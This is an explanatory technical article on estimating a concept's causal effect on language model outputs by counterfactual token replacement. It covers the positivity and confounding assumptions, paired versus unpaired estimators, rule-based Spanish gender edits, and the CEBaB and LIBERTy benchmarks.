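# Counterfactual token replacement and the positivity assumption in estimating concept effects in language models

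## What a concept's effect on a language model's output means

Counterfactual token replacement is a method for estimating how much a concept, such as grammatical gender or the sentiment of a review, affects a language model's output. A researcher changes the words that express the concept, leaves the rest of the text alone, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. The researcher then averages the differences over many texts to estimate the concept's average effect. The accuracy of this estimate depends on assumptions from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. One assumption, positivity, requires that every value of the concept be possible in every context the researcher makes a claim about.

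### Tokens, outputs and concepts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. (Models such as BERT compute the same kind of distribution for a hidden word in the middle of a text.) Researchers usually calculate a single number, f, from the distribution, such as the probability of a particular word, or of the label "positive" when the model serves as a classifier.

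A concept is a property of a text, such as sentiment, that can take different values. In an example from *MindCraft* (2025), replacing one token turns "The movie was great" into "The movie was terrible" and changes the sentiment. The context is everything in the text other than the concept, which in this example is "The movie was". If C is the concept and Z is the context, a text is a combination of their values, (c, z), and the model's output for that text is f(c, z).

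In longer texts, a concept is rarely confined to a single word. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) treats a concept as a higher-level unit than a word because a classifier trained on news articles with a politician's name removed can probably still predict which politician each article discusses.

### Decoding, correlation and effect

Sentiment has an effect on a model's output if changing the sentiment of a text, and nothing else, would change the output. Someone who claims that a model "responds to sentiment" may mean this, or may mean that the sentiment of a text can be recovered from the model's internal activations or that the model's outputs differ between positive and negative texts, neither of which is a claim about an effect.

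Researchers test for recoverable information with a probe, a classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and the recent survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) agree that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the output depends on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence for a probe that detects truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They broke the activations down into narrower features and removed some of them. Removing features that weighed heavily in both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped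 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the contrast shrank to about 12 versus 8.5 percent, so its size is less certain than its direction.

Activations can also affect a model's output when a probe recovers little about the concept from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such activations in vision models that count objects, where swapping them flips the prediction even though a probe recovers little about the count. An accurate probe also does not always detect the concept itself. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) could predict grammatical gender from a model's representations of Spanish sentences with more than 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy was about 60 percent, close to chance, on data to which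 they had added versions of the sentences with the gender switched. The original probe had presumably relied on other words that tend to accompany one gender.

Comparing outputs instead of activations brings the inquiry closer to behaviour, but a difference in output between positive and negative reviews is still a correlation, since the reviews may also differ in subject, length and vocabulary. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) puts decodability and correlation on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Evidence from that rung does not justify claims about interventions, which are one rung higher. In the paper's example, if the activations at some layer predict whether a model refuses harmful requests, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable there. To conclude that the layer influences refusal, the researcher has to alter the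 activations and see whether the refusals change. Token replacement follows the same logic but alters the input text instead of the activations.

### Individual and average effects

The individual effect of a concept in context z is the difference between two outputs:

f(c₁, z) − f(c₀, z)

If c₁ is positive sentiment and c₀ negative, the individual effect in the example is the output for "The movie was great" minus the output for "The movie was terrible". The average effect is the expectation of this difference, that is, its mean weighted by how probable each context is:

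E[f(c₁, Z) − f(c₀, Z)]

The average effect is an expectation over the contexts in a target population. The researcher has to state which population, because the same model can show a large effect in film reviews and none in legal contracts. The average can also be near zero when individual effects are large but in opposite directions.

Some researchers let f be a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. In *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) keep the effect as a list of differences. Feder and colleagues add up the absolute values of the differences. If the average probabilities for three labels are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under one concept value and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 under the other, their measure of the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. A single figure is convenient, but it doesn't show which label became more probable.

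### Setting a value and observing it

Pearl's do-operator denotes an intervention. The expression do(C = c) means setting the concept C to the value c, whatever value it would otherwise have had, without changing anything that normally determines it. Conditioning on C = c means selecting the texts in which the concept already has that value. For example, finding the word "terrible" in a review gives us evidence about the film and the rest of the review, but inserting the word ourselves gives us no evidence about either.

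An example with invented numbers shows how much the results can differ. Let f be the probability that the next word is "funny", and suppose half of all reviews are about comedies and half are about horror films.

| Film | Output, positive review | Output, negative review | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Horror | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Setting every review's sentiment first to positive and then to negative gives mean outputs of 0.17 and 0.11, so the average effect is 0.06. Suppose critics prefer comedies, so that comedies make up 80 percent of the positive reviews and 20 percent of the negative ones. Sorting the existing reviews by sentiment then gives means of 0.248 for the positive group and 0.056 for the negative group. The difference is 0.192, more than three times the effect, and most of it comes from the different mix of films in the two groups.

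In symbols, the two procedures weight the same outputs differently:

- setting: E[f | do(C = c)] = Σ f(c, z) p(z)
- conditioning: E[f | C = c] = Σ f(c, z) p(z | c)

Both sums run over all contexts z. They must be equal when the context is independent of the concept, so that p(z | c) equals p(z), but such independence is rare in ordinary text.

The name for the average effect in machine learning comes from work on images. Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of C on a classifier f as

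CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image and C = 1 means that the concept is present. Statisticians know this quantity as the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. Goyal and his co-authors allow the expectation to run over any distribution of images that the researcher chooses, including one that the classifier never saw in training. They also warn against a tempting shortcut: to select all the images that contain a bicycle is to condition on the bicycle, and the result is no effect at all in their sense.

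In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images of a single coloured bar. In the data, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red, compared with 10 percent of the vertical ones. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and when they switched the colour of the bars in the test images, they found a causal concept effect of zero. TCAV, an existing score for how far a concept explains a classifier's decisions, was 1.0 for colour, even though the network did not depend on the correlation between colour and orientation. Feder and colleagues later extended the definition of the causal concept effect from images to text.

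### Where the correlation comes from

A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, shows why concept and context go together in text. In a simplified version of the graph that Amini and colleagues use, the meaning that the writer wants to convey (U) affects both the concept (C) and the context (Z). C and Z both affect the text, which affects the model's output. For example, enjoying a comedy leads a critic to write "great" and also to mention jokes and comic actors in the rest of the review.

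The concept C is therefore connected to the output by two paths. One runs from C through the text to the output and carries C's effect. The other, called a backdoor path, runs against the arrow from C to U, then through Z and the text to the output. It carries no influence of C but produces a correlation between C and the output. Confounding is the difference in output that arises because contexts differ between concept values. The operation do(C = c) removes the arrow from U to C and so blocks the backdoor path, while conditioning on C = c leaves it open.

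Feder and colleagues describe a case in which the confounding would matter to a user. A classifier predicts the sentiment of political commentary, and its predictions correlate with the politician being discussed. The same correlation could arise because the classifier is politically biased or because it responds to adjectives, which are harsher when commentators dislike the politician.

The graph above has no arrow from C to Z, which is a simplification, because the choice of politician also shapes the topics of an article. Toker and colleagues define the individual effect to include such knock-on changes. They keep fixed the random inputs behind a text, such as the persona of its supposed author, change one concept, and let every concept that depends on it change as well. The formula f(c₁, z) − f(c₀, z) excludes knock-on changes because z is the same in both terms. Their definition therefore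 gives the total effect and the formula gives the direct effect, and the two numbers differ when the concept influences its context.

### What an estimate has to assume

In most sciences, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit. For example, a patient either took the drug or did not. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey, uses the standard term for this, the fundamental problem of causal inference. A researcher can run the same language model on two versions of a text, and if its computation involves no random sampling, each version has exactly one output. This solves only part of the problem, because the researcher still needs the second version. Collections of reviews do not normally include a copy of each review with only the sentiment changed, so *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, provides such copies,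 written by people.

A researcher who wants an average effect must either make the missing texts or infer their outputs from other texts. The usual set of assumptions under which the inference is valid has three members, which Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, list for epidemiology and the survey lists for text:

- Consistency: the output for a text that has concept value c is the output that setting the concept to c would have produced, whichever way the text expresses it.
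- No unmeasured confounding (also "ignorability" or "exchangeability"): among texts with the same measured context, the concept value is independent of the outputs that the model would give under each value.
- Positivity: every concept value has a probability above zero in every context of the target population.

Editing the input directly is mainly meant to rule out confounding. Both sides of the comparison share the same context, so differences between contexts, measured or not, cannot affect the result. This is a considerable advantage because, with naturally occurring texts, the assumption of no confounding is untestable in practice, as *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The edit serves the same role as random assignment in an experiment. According to the survey by Feder and colleagues, random assignment guarantees ignorability and positivity by design, but not consistency.

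Editing a concept in a text guarantees less than randomly assigning treatment in a trial. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that every edit changes some wording along with the concept, so whether consistency holds remains an open question. Editing doesn't guarantee positivity either. A coin toss can assign either treatment to any patient in a trial, but some contexts admit only one value of a concept. A researcher can still type the other value there, but doing so doesn't give the combination a probability above zero in the target population.

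## Making a counterfactual pair by replacing tokens

Replacing one word is enough to change the sentiment of "The movie was great", but other sentences need more than one change. If someone replaces "excellent" with "terrible" in "an excellent meal", the article has to change from "an" to "a". The full procedure has five steps:

1. Find the tokens that express the concept.
2. Replace them with tokens that express the other value.
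3. Change any other words that must agree with the replacements.
4. Leave the rest of the text alone.
5. Check that the new text is well formed, that the concept has changed and that nothing else has.

### One replacement that forces others

In Spanish, the third step is often the largest. Amini and colleagues use the sentence "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code"), in which the programmer is grammatically masculine. The feminine counterpart is "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". One noun has changed gender, but three of the six words are different:

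| Original | Edited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| El | La | The article agrees with the noun |
| programador | programadora | This is the noun whose gender changes |
| talentoso | talentosa | The adjective agrees with the noun |
| escribió | escribió | The verb form does not mark gender |
| el | el | This article agrees with "código" |
| código | código | This noun keeps its own gender |

Replacing the noun alone would give "El programadora talentoso", which is ungrammatical. The model's output might then change because of the new gender or because of the error, and we could not tell which from the pair. Replacing every "el" with "la" would also fail, since the second "el" belongs to a different noun. The person or program making the pair has to know which words depend on which. Changing the number from singular to plural affects the verb too, as in "Los programadores talentosos escribieron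 el código".

### Agreement and side effects

Amini and colleagues explain why these extra replacements still follow the rule that only the concept should change. They treat each word form as a combination of a lemma, which is the word's dictionary form, and grammatical features such as gender and number. They then list only the features that do not depend on another word. In the example, the list contains only the features of "programador" and "código". The article and the adjective take their gender from the noun, so changing them is part of the same intervention.

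A side effect is a change to something that could have stayed the same under the new value. If the edited sentence described the programmer as "brillante" instead of "talentosa", the feminine noun would not have required that change, and the new adjective could cause part of any difference in output.

Some words fit one value of a concept better than the other, even though grammar doesn't require them to agree with it. Amini and colleagues change "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies") to "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"), which is grammatical but odd. They keep the verb phrase because it is part of the context and because the edit is supposed to separate grammatical gender from the meanings that usually accompany it. Replacing the verb phrase with an activity more typical of men would restore the correlation between gender and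 meaning.

The rules of grammar determine which changes are compulsory when editing for gender or number, but there are no such rules for sentiment. In an example from *CEBaB*, an editor has to make the judgement of the food negative in the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". The result is "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". In the original, "excellent" described both the lobster and the decor, so an editor who replaces it with "terrible" has to add it back before "decor" to preserve that praise. This addition is necessary only because someone decided beforehand that the judgement of the decor should stay fixed. For concepts like sentiment, a researcher therefore needs to list the properties to preserve before the editing begins.

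### An algorithm for Spanish sentences

Amini and colleagues wrote an algorithm that uses dependency trees to make large numbers of pairs from real sentences. A dependency tree attaches each word of a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. In the example, the verb "escribió" is at the top, and "programador" and "código" are attached to it. "El" and "talentoso" are attached to "programador", and the second "el" is attached to "código".

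The algorithm starts at the top of the tree and follows each branch to its end before it begins the next. When it reaches a noun that it can change, it copies the sentence and uses rules to convert the noun in the copy to the other gender or number. If the noun is the subject, the verb above it changes to match. The algorithm then re-inflects the determiners and adjectives attached to the noun, and any adjectives attached to those adjectives. Everything else outside the branch stays the same, so the article of "código" does not change.

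The algorithm makes a separate copy of the sentence for each suitable noun, so one sentence can yield several pairs. Changing the number of "código" would give a second pair, with the copy ending in "los códigos". The algorithm skips "código" when changing gender, since nouns for things have a fixed gender in Spanish. A few nouns for people, such as "madre" and "padre", have unrelated forms for the two genders. Amini and colleagues treat these as two forms of one hypothetical lemma, parenthood.

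Sentences with the verb "to be" need special treatment because the rest of the sentence must agree with the noun after the verb. For example, making "programadores" singular in "Mis hermanos son programadores" ("My brothers are programmers") also requires changing the possessive, subject and verb, which gives "Mi hermano es programador". The program must also handle contractions. Spanish merges "a" with "el" but not with "la", so "al programador" ("to the programmer") becomes "a la programadora" when the noun becomes feminine.

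Token replacement predates its use for measuring effects. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) applied it to training data to make models less stereotyped. Swapping gendered words was already a common remedy in English, but it produced ungrammatical sentences in languages with gender agreement. As summarised in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the solution was to analyse the sentence, change a gendered word, infer the new grammatical tags of the other words, and re-inflect them.

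To check their algorithm, Amini and colleagues asked a native Spanish speaker to judge whether 100 edited sentences were grammatical. They drew the sentences evenly from two Spanish corpora, from gender and number edits, and from both values of each. The speaker accepted 73 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 82 percent. The rate was 76 percent for gender and 70 percent for number, but this is a difference of only three sentences out of 50 and could easily be chance.

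About a quarter of the edited sentences are therefore faulty. Amini and colleagues consider this acceptable given the complexity of real sentences. The errors could still bias an estimate, because they occur only in the edited sentence of a pair. In the larger corpus, the sentences used for training and development contain 1,029 masculine nouns for people or animals and only 203 feminine ones. Most edits there change masculine to feminine, so most errors end up in feminine sentences, unless the algorithm is much less reliable in the other direction. A model that reacts to bad grammar would then appear to react to gender. The speaker also judged only grammaticality, so the 73 percent doesn't measure how often the edits preserved the rest of the meaning.

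### Other sources of pairs

Rules of inflection cannot turn a good restaurant into a bad one, and even where they apply, complicated sentences cause errors. Researchers therefore also obtain pairs in four other ways, which differ in what stays fixed between the two texts:

| Source | What stays fixed | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with slots | Every word outside the slot | Writing templates and word lists | Sentence types that nobody wrote a template for |
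| Edits by people | Whatever the editor preserves | Paying editors and checkers | Control over wording |
| Edits by a language model | The properties named in the prompt, if the model complies | A model run for every edit, plus checks | Properties that the prompt does not name |
| A specified causal model | The random inputs behind the text | Building the model and generating all texts | The way people write |

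A template is a sentence frame with a slot for the word that will change. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used templates such as "The nurse said that" to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. After this prompt, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent as the next word and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 percent and the ratio is 13.1. The paper expresses the effect as the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93, instead of a difference.

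All the words outside the slot are identical, so no agreement error can occur. But the replacement changes more than gender, because it also removes the profession. This suits Vig and colleagues, who compare the model's response to a stereotyped job with its response to a word that is male by definition. This comparison does not measure the effect of gender with the job held fixed.

The edit is cleaner in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), which builds its prompts from templates. The researchers changed the number of a sentence's subject, for example from "author" to "authors", and measured how the model's preference between the singular and plural verb changed. English "the" has no plural form, and the prompt stops just before the verb, so no other word has to change to agree with the subject. Agreement,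 which Amini and colleagues had to produce by rule, is the outcome this study measures. The researchers drew 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures by combining words from a fixed vocabulary. They used these artificial prompts rather than corpus sentences because some nouns and verbs often occur together in training data, which could help the model choose a verb form for reasons unrelated to number.

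Templates provide this control but cover only part of the language. For GPT-2 models, Finlayson and colleagues found relative effects between about 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. The effects were larger when adverbs came between them and smaller when a phrase containing another noun did, as in "The mother behind the cars". An average over template sentences therefore depends on which structures the researcher chose to include. Amini and colleagues object to templates because the sentences are not a sample of the language that the average is supposed to describe.

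Templates can also take a lot of work outside English. Amini and colleagues translated two English template sets into Spanish for comparison, but machine translation tends to give professions their stereotypical gender. They put "handsome" or "pretty" before the nouns to get the intended gender and discarded the translations that still had the wrong one, which left 2,740 pairs.

**Edits by people.** *CEBaB* used paid crowdworkers to edit reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the judgement of the food negative, and had to keep everything else constant. The benchmark covers four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), each of which can be positive, negative or unmentioned. It grew from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the four concepts in each text, and five gave the text an overall rating of one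 to five stars. For 99 percent of the edits, the majority label matched the goal.

A pair in *CEBaB* consists of two texts that come from the same original and differ in the label of only one concept. The reference effect of a change in a concept is the average change in a classifier's output across all pairs with that change. The effect on human readers can be calculated the same way from their star ratings. When the judgement of the food went from negative to positive, readers' ratings rose by 1.84 stars on average, and the predictions of a BERT model trained on the reviews rose by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42. Readers' ratings and the model's predictions are different outcomes, so the effect on readers cannot be used as the effect on the model.

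*CEBaB* uses its reference effects to test explanation methods, here meaning procedures that predict how a concept affects a model's output without seeing the edited text. The researchers measured the distance between each prediction and the reference effect. They compared the methods with a simple baseline, which finds another review that appears to have the concept labels the edited text would have and subtracts the outputs as if that review were the edit. Most methods, including TCAV and CausaLM, did worse than this baseline. Only two reached the best score on any of the three distance measures.

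The labels show that the workers changed the intended concept and preserved the other three, but they do not cover length, tone or vocabulary. The workers sometimes rewrote most of a review. On a scale from 0 (identical texts) to 1 (entirely different texts), the distances between originals and edits cluster around 0.28 and 0.77. Much of the wording in such pairs differs in ways that changing the concept did not require. The texts are also short and all concern restaurants.

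A language model can write the counterfactual edits in place of paid writers. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) describes prompting a model with the concept to change and the confounding concepts to preserve. The edits led to accurate explanations, but running a large model for every text was expensive.

More recent prompts restrict the editor further. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), the model may edit only the clauses that state the concept. For a question about an Asian person and a Black person, it swaps the two descriptions, leaves every other clause unchanged and comments on whether the question is still coherent. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) requires the editor to preserve even awkward phrasing. The editor may also declare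 an edit infeasible, which a rule-based program can't do unless someone builds in that option.

In the same work, a second model judges each edit, given only the original, the new version and the intended value. Five automatic checks then confirm that the text has changed and that its gender markers match the edit, search for leftover profession words and banned substitute titles, and reject versions whose word count is below 0.75 or above 1.30 times the original. The length check is loose, since a 100-word text could lose 25 words and still pass. Such checks catch only the failures that someone anticipated. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that generated counterfactuals can also change the profession of the person in the text.

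### Pairs from a specified causal model

The pairs in *LIBERTy* are generated rather than edited. Toker and colleagues published this benchmark in July 2026, partly in response to the limits of *CEBaB*, which came out four years earlier. They object that a person editing a text only guesses what it would have been under another concept value. In *LIBERTy*, the process that generates the texts determines this.

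The researchers begin with a causal graph of concepts and an equation that calculates each concept's value from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses all the values, using a persona for personal details and a template for structure. The template is an outline of the whole document, not a sentence with a slot. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recompute those that depend on it and have GPT-4o write the text again from the same random inputs. GPT-4o always chooses the most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't cause any differences between the two versions.

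One of the equations for a set of interviews with nurses makes length of service depend on age. Both variables have three levels, 0 to 2, and length of service is 0.8 times the age level plus noise, rounded to the nearest level. Suppose the noise for one nurse is 0.1. At the lowest age level, the sum is 0.1, which rounds to 0, or four to nine years of service. Setting her age to the highest level gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, or 20 to 25 years. The new interview therefore describes an older nurse with a longer career, and her seniority may change too. Replacing tokens while keeping the context fixed would have changed only her age.

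The benchmark has three sets of texts, each of which averages more than 300 words:

- Interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence (1,317 pairs).
- Posts on a medical forum, from which it predicts a disease (932 pairs).
- Personal statements from job applicants, from which it predicts the applicant's quality (998 pairs).

Thirteen people checked a sample and found, on average, 94 percent of the concept values in the texts, but only 85 percent in the job applications, perhaps because GPT-4o is reluctant to state sensitive attributes. If the missing value is the one that changed, the two texts may not differ in the concept. The same people also rated how plausible it was that one person had written both texts in parallel worlds, giving an average of 4.4 out of 5.

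Toker and colleagues compute the reference effects as in *CEBaB*. To measure how sensitive a model is to a concept, they also add up the absolute changes across labels, as Feder and colleagues do. For the nurse's age, this sum was 1.05 for a small Qwen-2.5 model trained on the interviews and 0.30 for GPT-4o, which was not trained on them. They suspect that GPT-4o's developers had trained it not to react to demographic attributes.

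They then tested eight explanation methods on five models. The most accurate was a form of matching, which finds existing texts that resemble the original but have the other concept value. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.55 for edits written by a language model. A second score measures how often a method correctly predicts which of two concept changes has the larger effect. Matching scored 0.74 and the edits scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. No method was close to perfect on either score.

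On *CEBaB*, edits by a language model had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that people and language models both make small changes when they edit, so a model scores better on a benchmark built from human edits if it imitates human editors. *LIBERTy* is the stronger test in this respect, because its reference effects do not depend on anyone's judgment of what makes a good edit.

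Three features of the comparison weaken this result as evidence against token replacement. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts available for matching, while Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the edits, so some of the advantage of matching may come from a shared style. Gemini-1.5-Pro is also several generations old. Finally, the reference effects include knock-on changes, such as the nurse's longer service, but the editing prompt did not contain the equations needed to work them out.

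A smaller experiment on the job applications compared four prompts for the editor. Toker and colleagues say the best prompt keeps confounding concepts fixed but lets the changed concept influence others, and they use it in the main tests. On average, however, the prompt that keeps every other concept fixed did better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an ordering score of 0.58 instead of 0.54. That prompt is the closest of the four to token replacement.

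## Averaging over pairs instead of comparing separate groups of sentences

A researcher could make counterfactual pairs and average their individual effects, or sort existing sentences by concept value and subtract one group's mean output from the other's. Both methods give a difference between two means, but they usually estimate different quantities.

### The paired and the unpaired estimator

Suppose a corpus has n sentences, and zᵢ is the context of sentence i. The paired estimator is the mean difference within pairs:

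(1/n) Σ [f(c₁, zᵢ) − f(c₀, zᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n sentences. If sentence i has the value c₁, the first output comes from the original sentence and the second from its edited version. If it has the value c₀, the two are swapped.

The unpaired estimator uses only the original sentences. If n₁ of them have the value c₁ and n₀ have the value c₀, it is

(1/n₁) Σ f(c₁, zᵢ) − (1/n₀) Σ f(c₀, zᵢ)

where the first sum runs over the c₁ sentences and the second over the c₀ sentences. Amini and colleagues call this the naive estimator.

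In the paired estimator, every context in the corpus counts once with each concept value. If the corpus is a random sample from the target population, these contexts follow p(z), and the expected value of the estimator is exactly the average effect. In the unpaired estimator, the first mean covers only the contexts that came with c₁, which follow p(z | c₁), and the second covers only those that came with c₀. Its expected value is therefore

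Σ f(c₁, z) p(z | c₁) − Σ f(c₀, z) p(z | c₀)

This is the result of conditioning on the concept instead of setting it.

In an invented example, half of all sentences are about the workplace and half are about home. The concept is the gender of a noun, and f is the probability the model gives to some word.

| Context | Masculine nouns | Output, masculine | Output, feminine | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
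| Workplace | 80% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Home | 20% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Of 100 sentences, 50 are about the workplace, and 40 of those have a masculine noun. So do 10 of the sentences about home. Editing all 100 sentences gives 100 pairs, each with a difference of 0.10, so the paired estimate is 0.10.

The masculine group has 40 workplace sentences and 10 home sentences, with a mean output of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54. The feminine group has the opposite mix, with a mean of 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.26. The unpaired estimate is 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28, almost three times the effect.

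To see where the extra 0.18 comes from, imagine that someone made every noun in the masculine group feminine. The group's mean output would fall to 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44. The drop from 0.54 to 0.44 is the effect of gender. The remaining gap, from 0.44 to 0.26, is between two groups that now both have feminine nouns, so it can only come from their different mix of workplace and home sentences. In general, the expected value of the unpaired estimator splits into two sums:

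Σ [f(c₁, z) − f(c₀, z)] p(z | c₁) + Σ f(c₀, z) [p(z | c₁) − p(z | c₀)]

The first sum is the average effect among texts with the value c₁, and the second is the confounding. Here the first sum equals the average effect in the whole population because gender has the same effect in both contexts.

Confounding can also lower an estimate, even enough to reverse its sign. If masculine nouns filled 20 percent of the workplace sentences and 80 percent of the home sentences, the mean output would be 0.36 for masculine nouns and 0.44 for feminine nouns. The unpaired estimate would be −0.08, although making a noun masculine still raises the output by 0.10 in every sentence. In either case, a larger corpus would only bring the estimate closer to the wrong number.

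The two estimators can also differ widely for real models. *RATE* (2024) uses rewritten texts to estimate how attributes such as length affect reward models, which score the answers of language models. Its estimates differed substantially from those of a naive group comparison across various reward models, attributes and datasets. Reward models' apparent preference for long answers may mostly be an artifact of such comparisons.

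### The adjustment formula

An unpaired corpus can still contain the information needed for the average effect. The adjustment formula shows how to extract it by replacing p(z | c) with p(z). Amini and colleagues prove it for their causal graph, and in the notation used here the proof has four lines:

1. E[f | do(C = c)] = Σ E[f | do(C = c), Z = z] p(z | do(C = c))
2. = Σ E[f | do(C = c), Z = z] p(z)
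3. = Σ E[f | C = c, Z = z] p(z)
4. = Σ f(c, z) p(z)

Line 1 splits the expectation by context. Line 2 holds because the graph has no arrow from the concept to the context, so setting the concept does not change the distribution of contexts. Line 3 replaces setting the concept with observing it, which is valid within a single context because fixing the context blocks every backdoor path between the concept and the output. Line 4 holds because the model's output depends only on the text, which c and z determine. Applying the formula to c₁ and c₀ and subtracting gives the average effect.

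For the third line to hold, Z must include everything that could open a backdoor path. Amini and colleagues list two such paths in their graph, one through the rest of the sentence and the other through the noun's lemma. Comparing the masculine form of "programmer" with the feminine form of "nurse" in otherwise identical sentences would leave the second path open, so the lemma counts as part of the context here.

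In the example, we apply the formula by comparing masculine with feminine sentences within each context. The difference is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 at work and 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 at home. Each context makes up half of the population, so the adjusted estimate is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. This equals the paired estimate but doesn't require editing any sentences.

This worked because the example has only two contexts and each occurs with nouns of both genders. In a real corpus, hardly any two sentences share their whole context, so most contexts occur with only one value. The paired estimator applies the same formula but uses an edited sentence to supply the missing value.

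### Paired and unpaired estimates in Spanish

In 2022, Amini and colleagues compared the two estimators on sentences from AnCora and GSD, two Spanish treebanks (collections of sentences with their dependency trees). They used multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa and a small Spanish GPT-2. These models are now outdated, so the results are useful today for what they show about the estimators.

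In the first experiments, f was BERT's representation of the noun whose gender or number changed. This representation is a long vector of activations, so the average effect was also a vector. To compare two estimates, the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths.

The paired estimates from AnCora and GSD were very similar to each other but less similar to the unpaired estimates. The researchers concluded that correlations between gender and context vary more between corpora than the effect does. A balanced version of the data gave similar results, so the imbalance between masculine and feminine nouns did not explain the difference.

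The choice of estimator mattered more for gender than for number. For the noun's representation, the cosine similarity between the paired and unpaired estimates was 0.80 for gender and 0.96 for number. Perhaps the rest of a sentence's content is less related to whether the sentence is about one programmer or several than to whether the programmer is a man or a woman.

The agreement between the estimates from the two treebanks shows that the paired estimate was not peculiar to one corpus, but it does not show that the estimate is accurate. The same algorithm edited both treebanks, so any mistake it made regularly would appear in both sets of pairs and make the two estimates more alike.

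Amini and colleagues also tested whether the average effect predicts how an edit changes the model's output for individual sentences. They hid a word from RoBERTa and recorded the model's predictions for it, first in the original sentence and then in the edited one. They then tried to predict the second set of probabilities by adding the average effect to the original representation. When the hidden word was a determiner (such as "el" or "la"), a gender edit shifted the predictions by 4.85 on the paper's measure of divergence. Adding the paired estimate left a divergence of 0.67, compared with 1.09 for the unpaired estimate.

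The paired estimate also came closer for nouns and adjectives when the edit changed gender. But when the edit changed number, the unpaired estimate was slightly closer for all three types of word, for example 1.92 against 2.05 for determiners. These differences are small compared with the variation between sentences and fit the earlier finding that the two estimates for number were almost parallel.

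The individual effects still varied a lot around their average. Amini and colleagues subtracted each pair's mean, leaving only the difference between its two members, and looked for the directions that accounted for most of the variation. The main direction was almost parallel to the paired estimate (cosine similarity of about 0.99). It accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in BERT and RoBERTa, while in GPT-2 the first one or two directions accounted for more than half. So in BERT and RoBERTa, most of the effect of a gender or number edit on a noun's representation depends on the sentence.

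Adding the edited version of every sentence to a corpus makes each context appear once with each gender, so the context no longer predicts the gender. This helps explain why the gender probe's accuracy fell to about 60 percent on the enlarged test data. On such a corpus, even the unpaired estimator gives the same result as the paired one, because both groups contain the same contexts.

The steep fall in accuracy occurred for probes that read the representation of the whole sentence. Probes that read the noun's own representation were nearly perfect on the original data and lost less accuracy. Training the probes on the enlarged corpus considerably raised their accuracy on that corpus, but not to the level the ordinary probes had reached on the original sentences.

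### Why templates answer for a different population

Template pairs go into the same paired estimator, but their contexts do not come from p(z). If q(z) is the distribution of contexts in the templates, the estimate approaches

Σ [f(c₁, z) − f(c₀, z)] q(z)

This is an average effect, free of confounding, for a population of template sentences. It equals the average effect in ordinary text only if the effect is the same for every sentence or the differences happen to cancel out.

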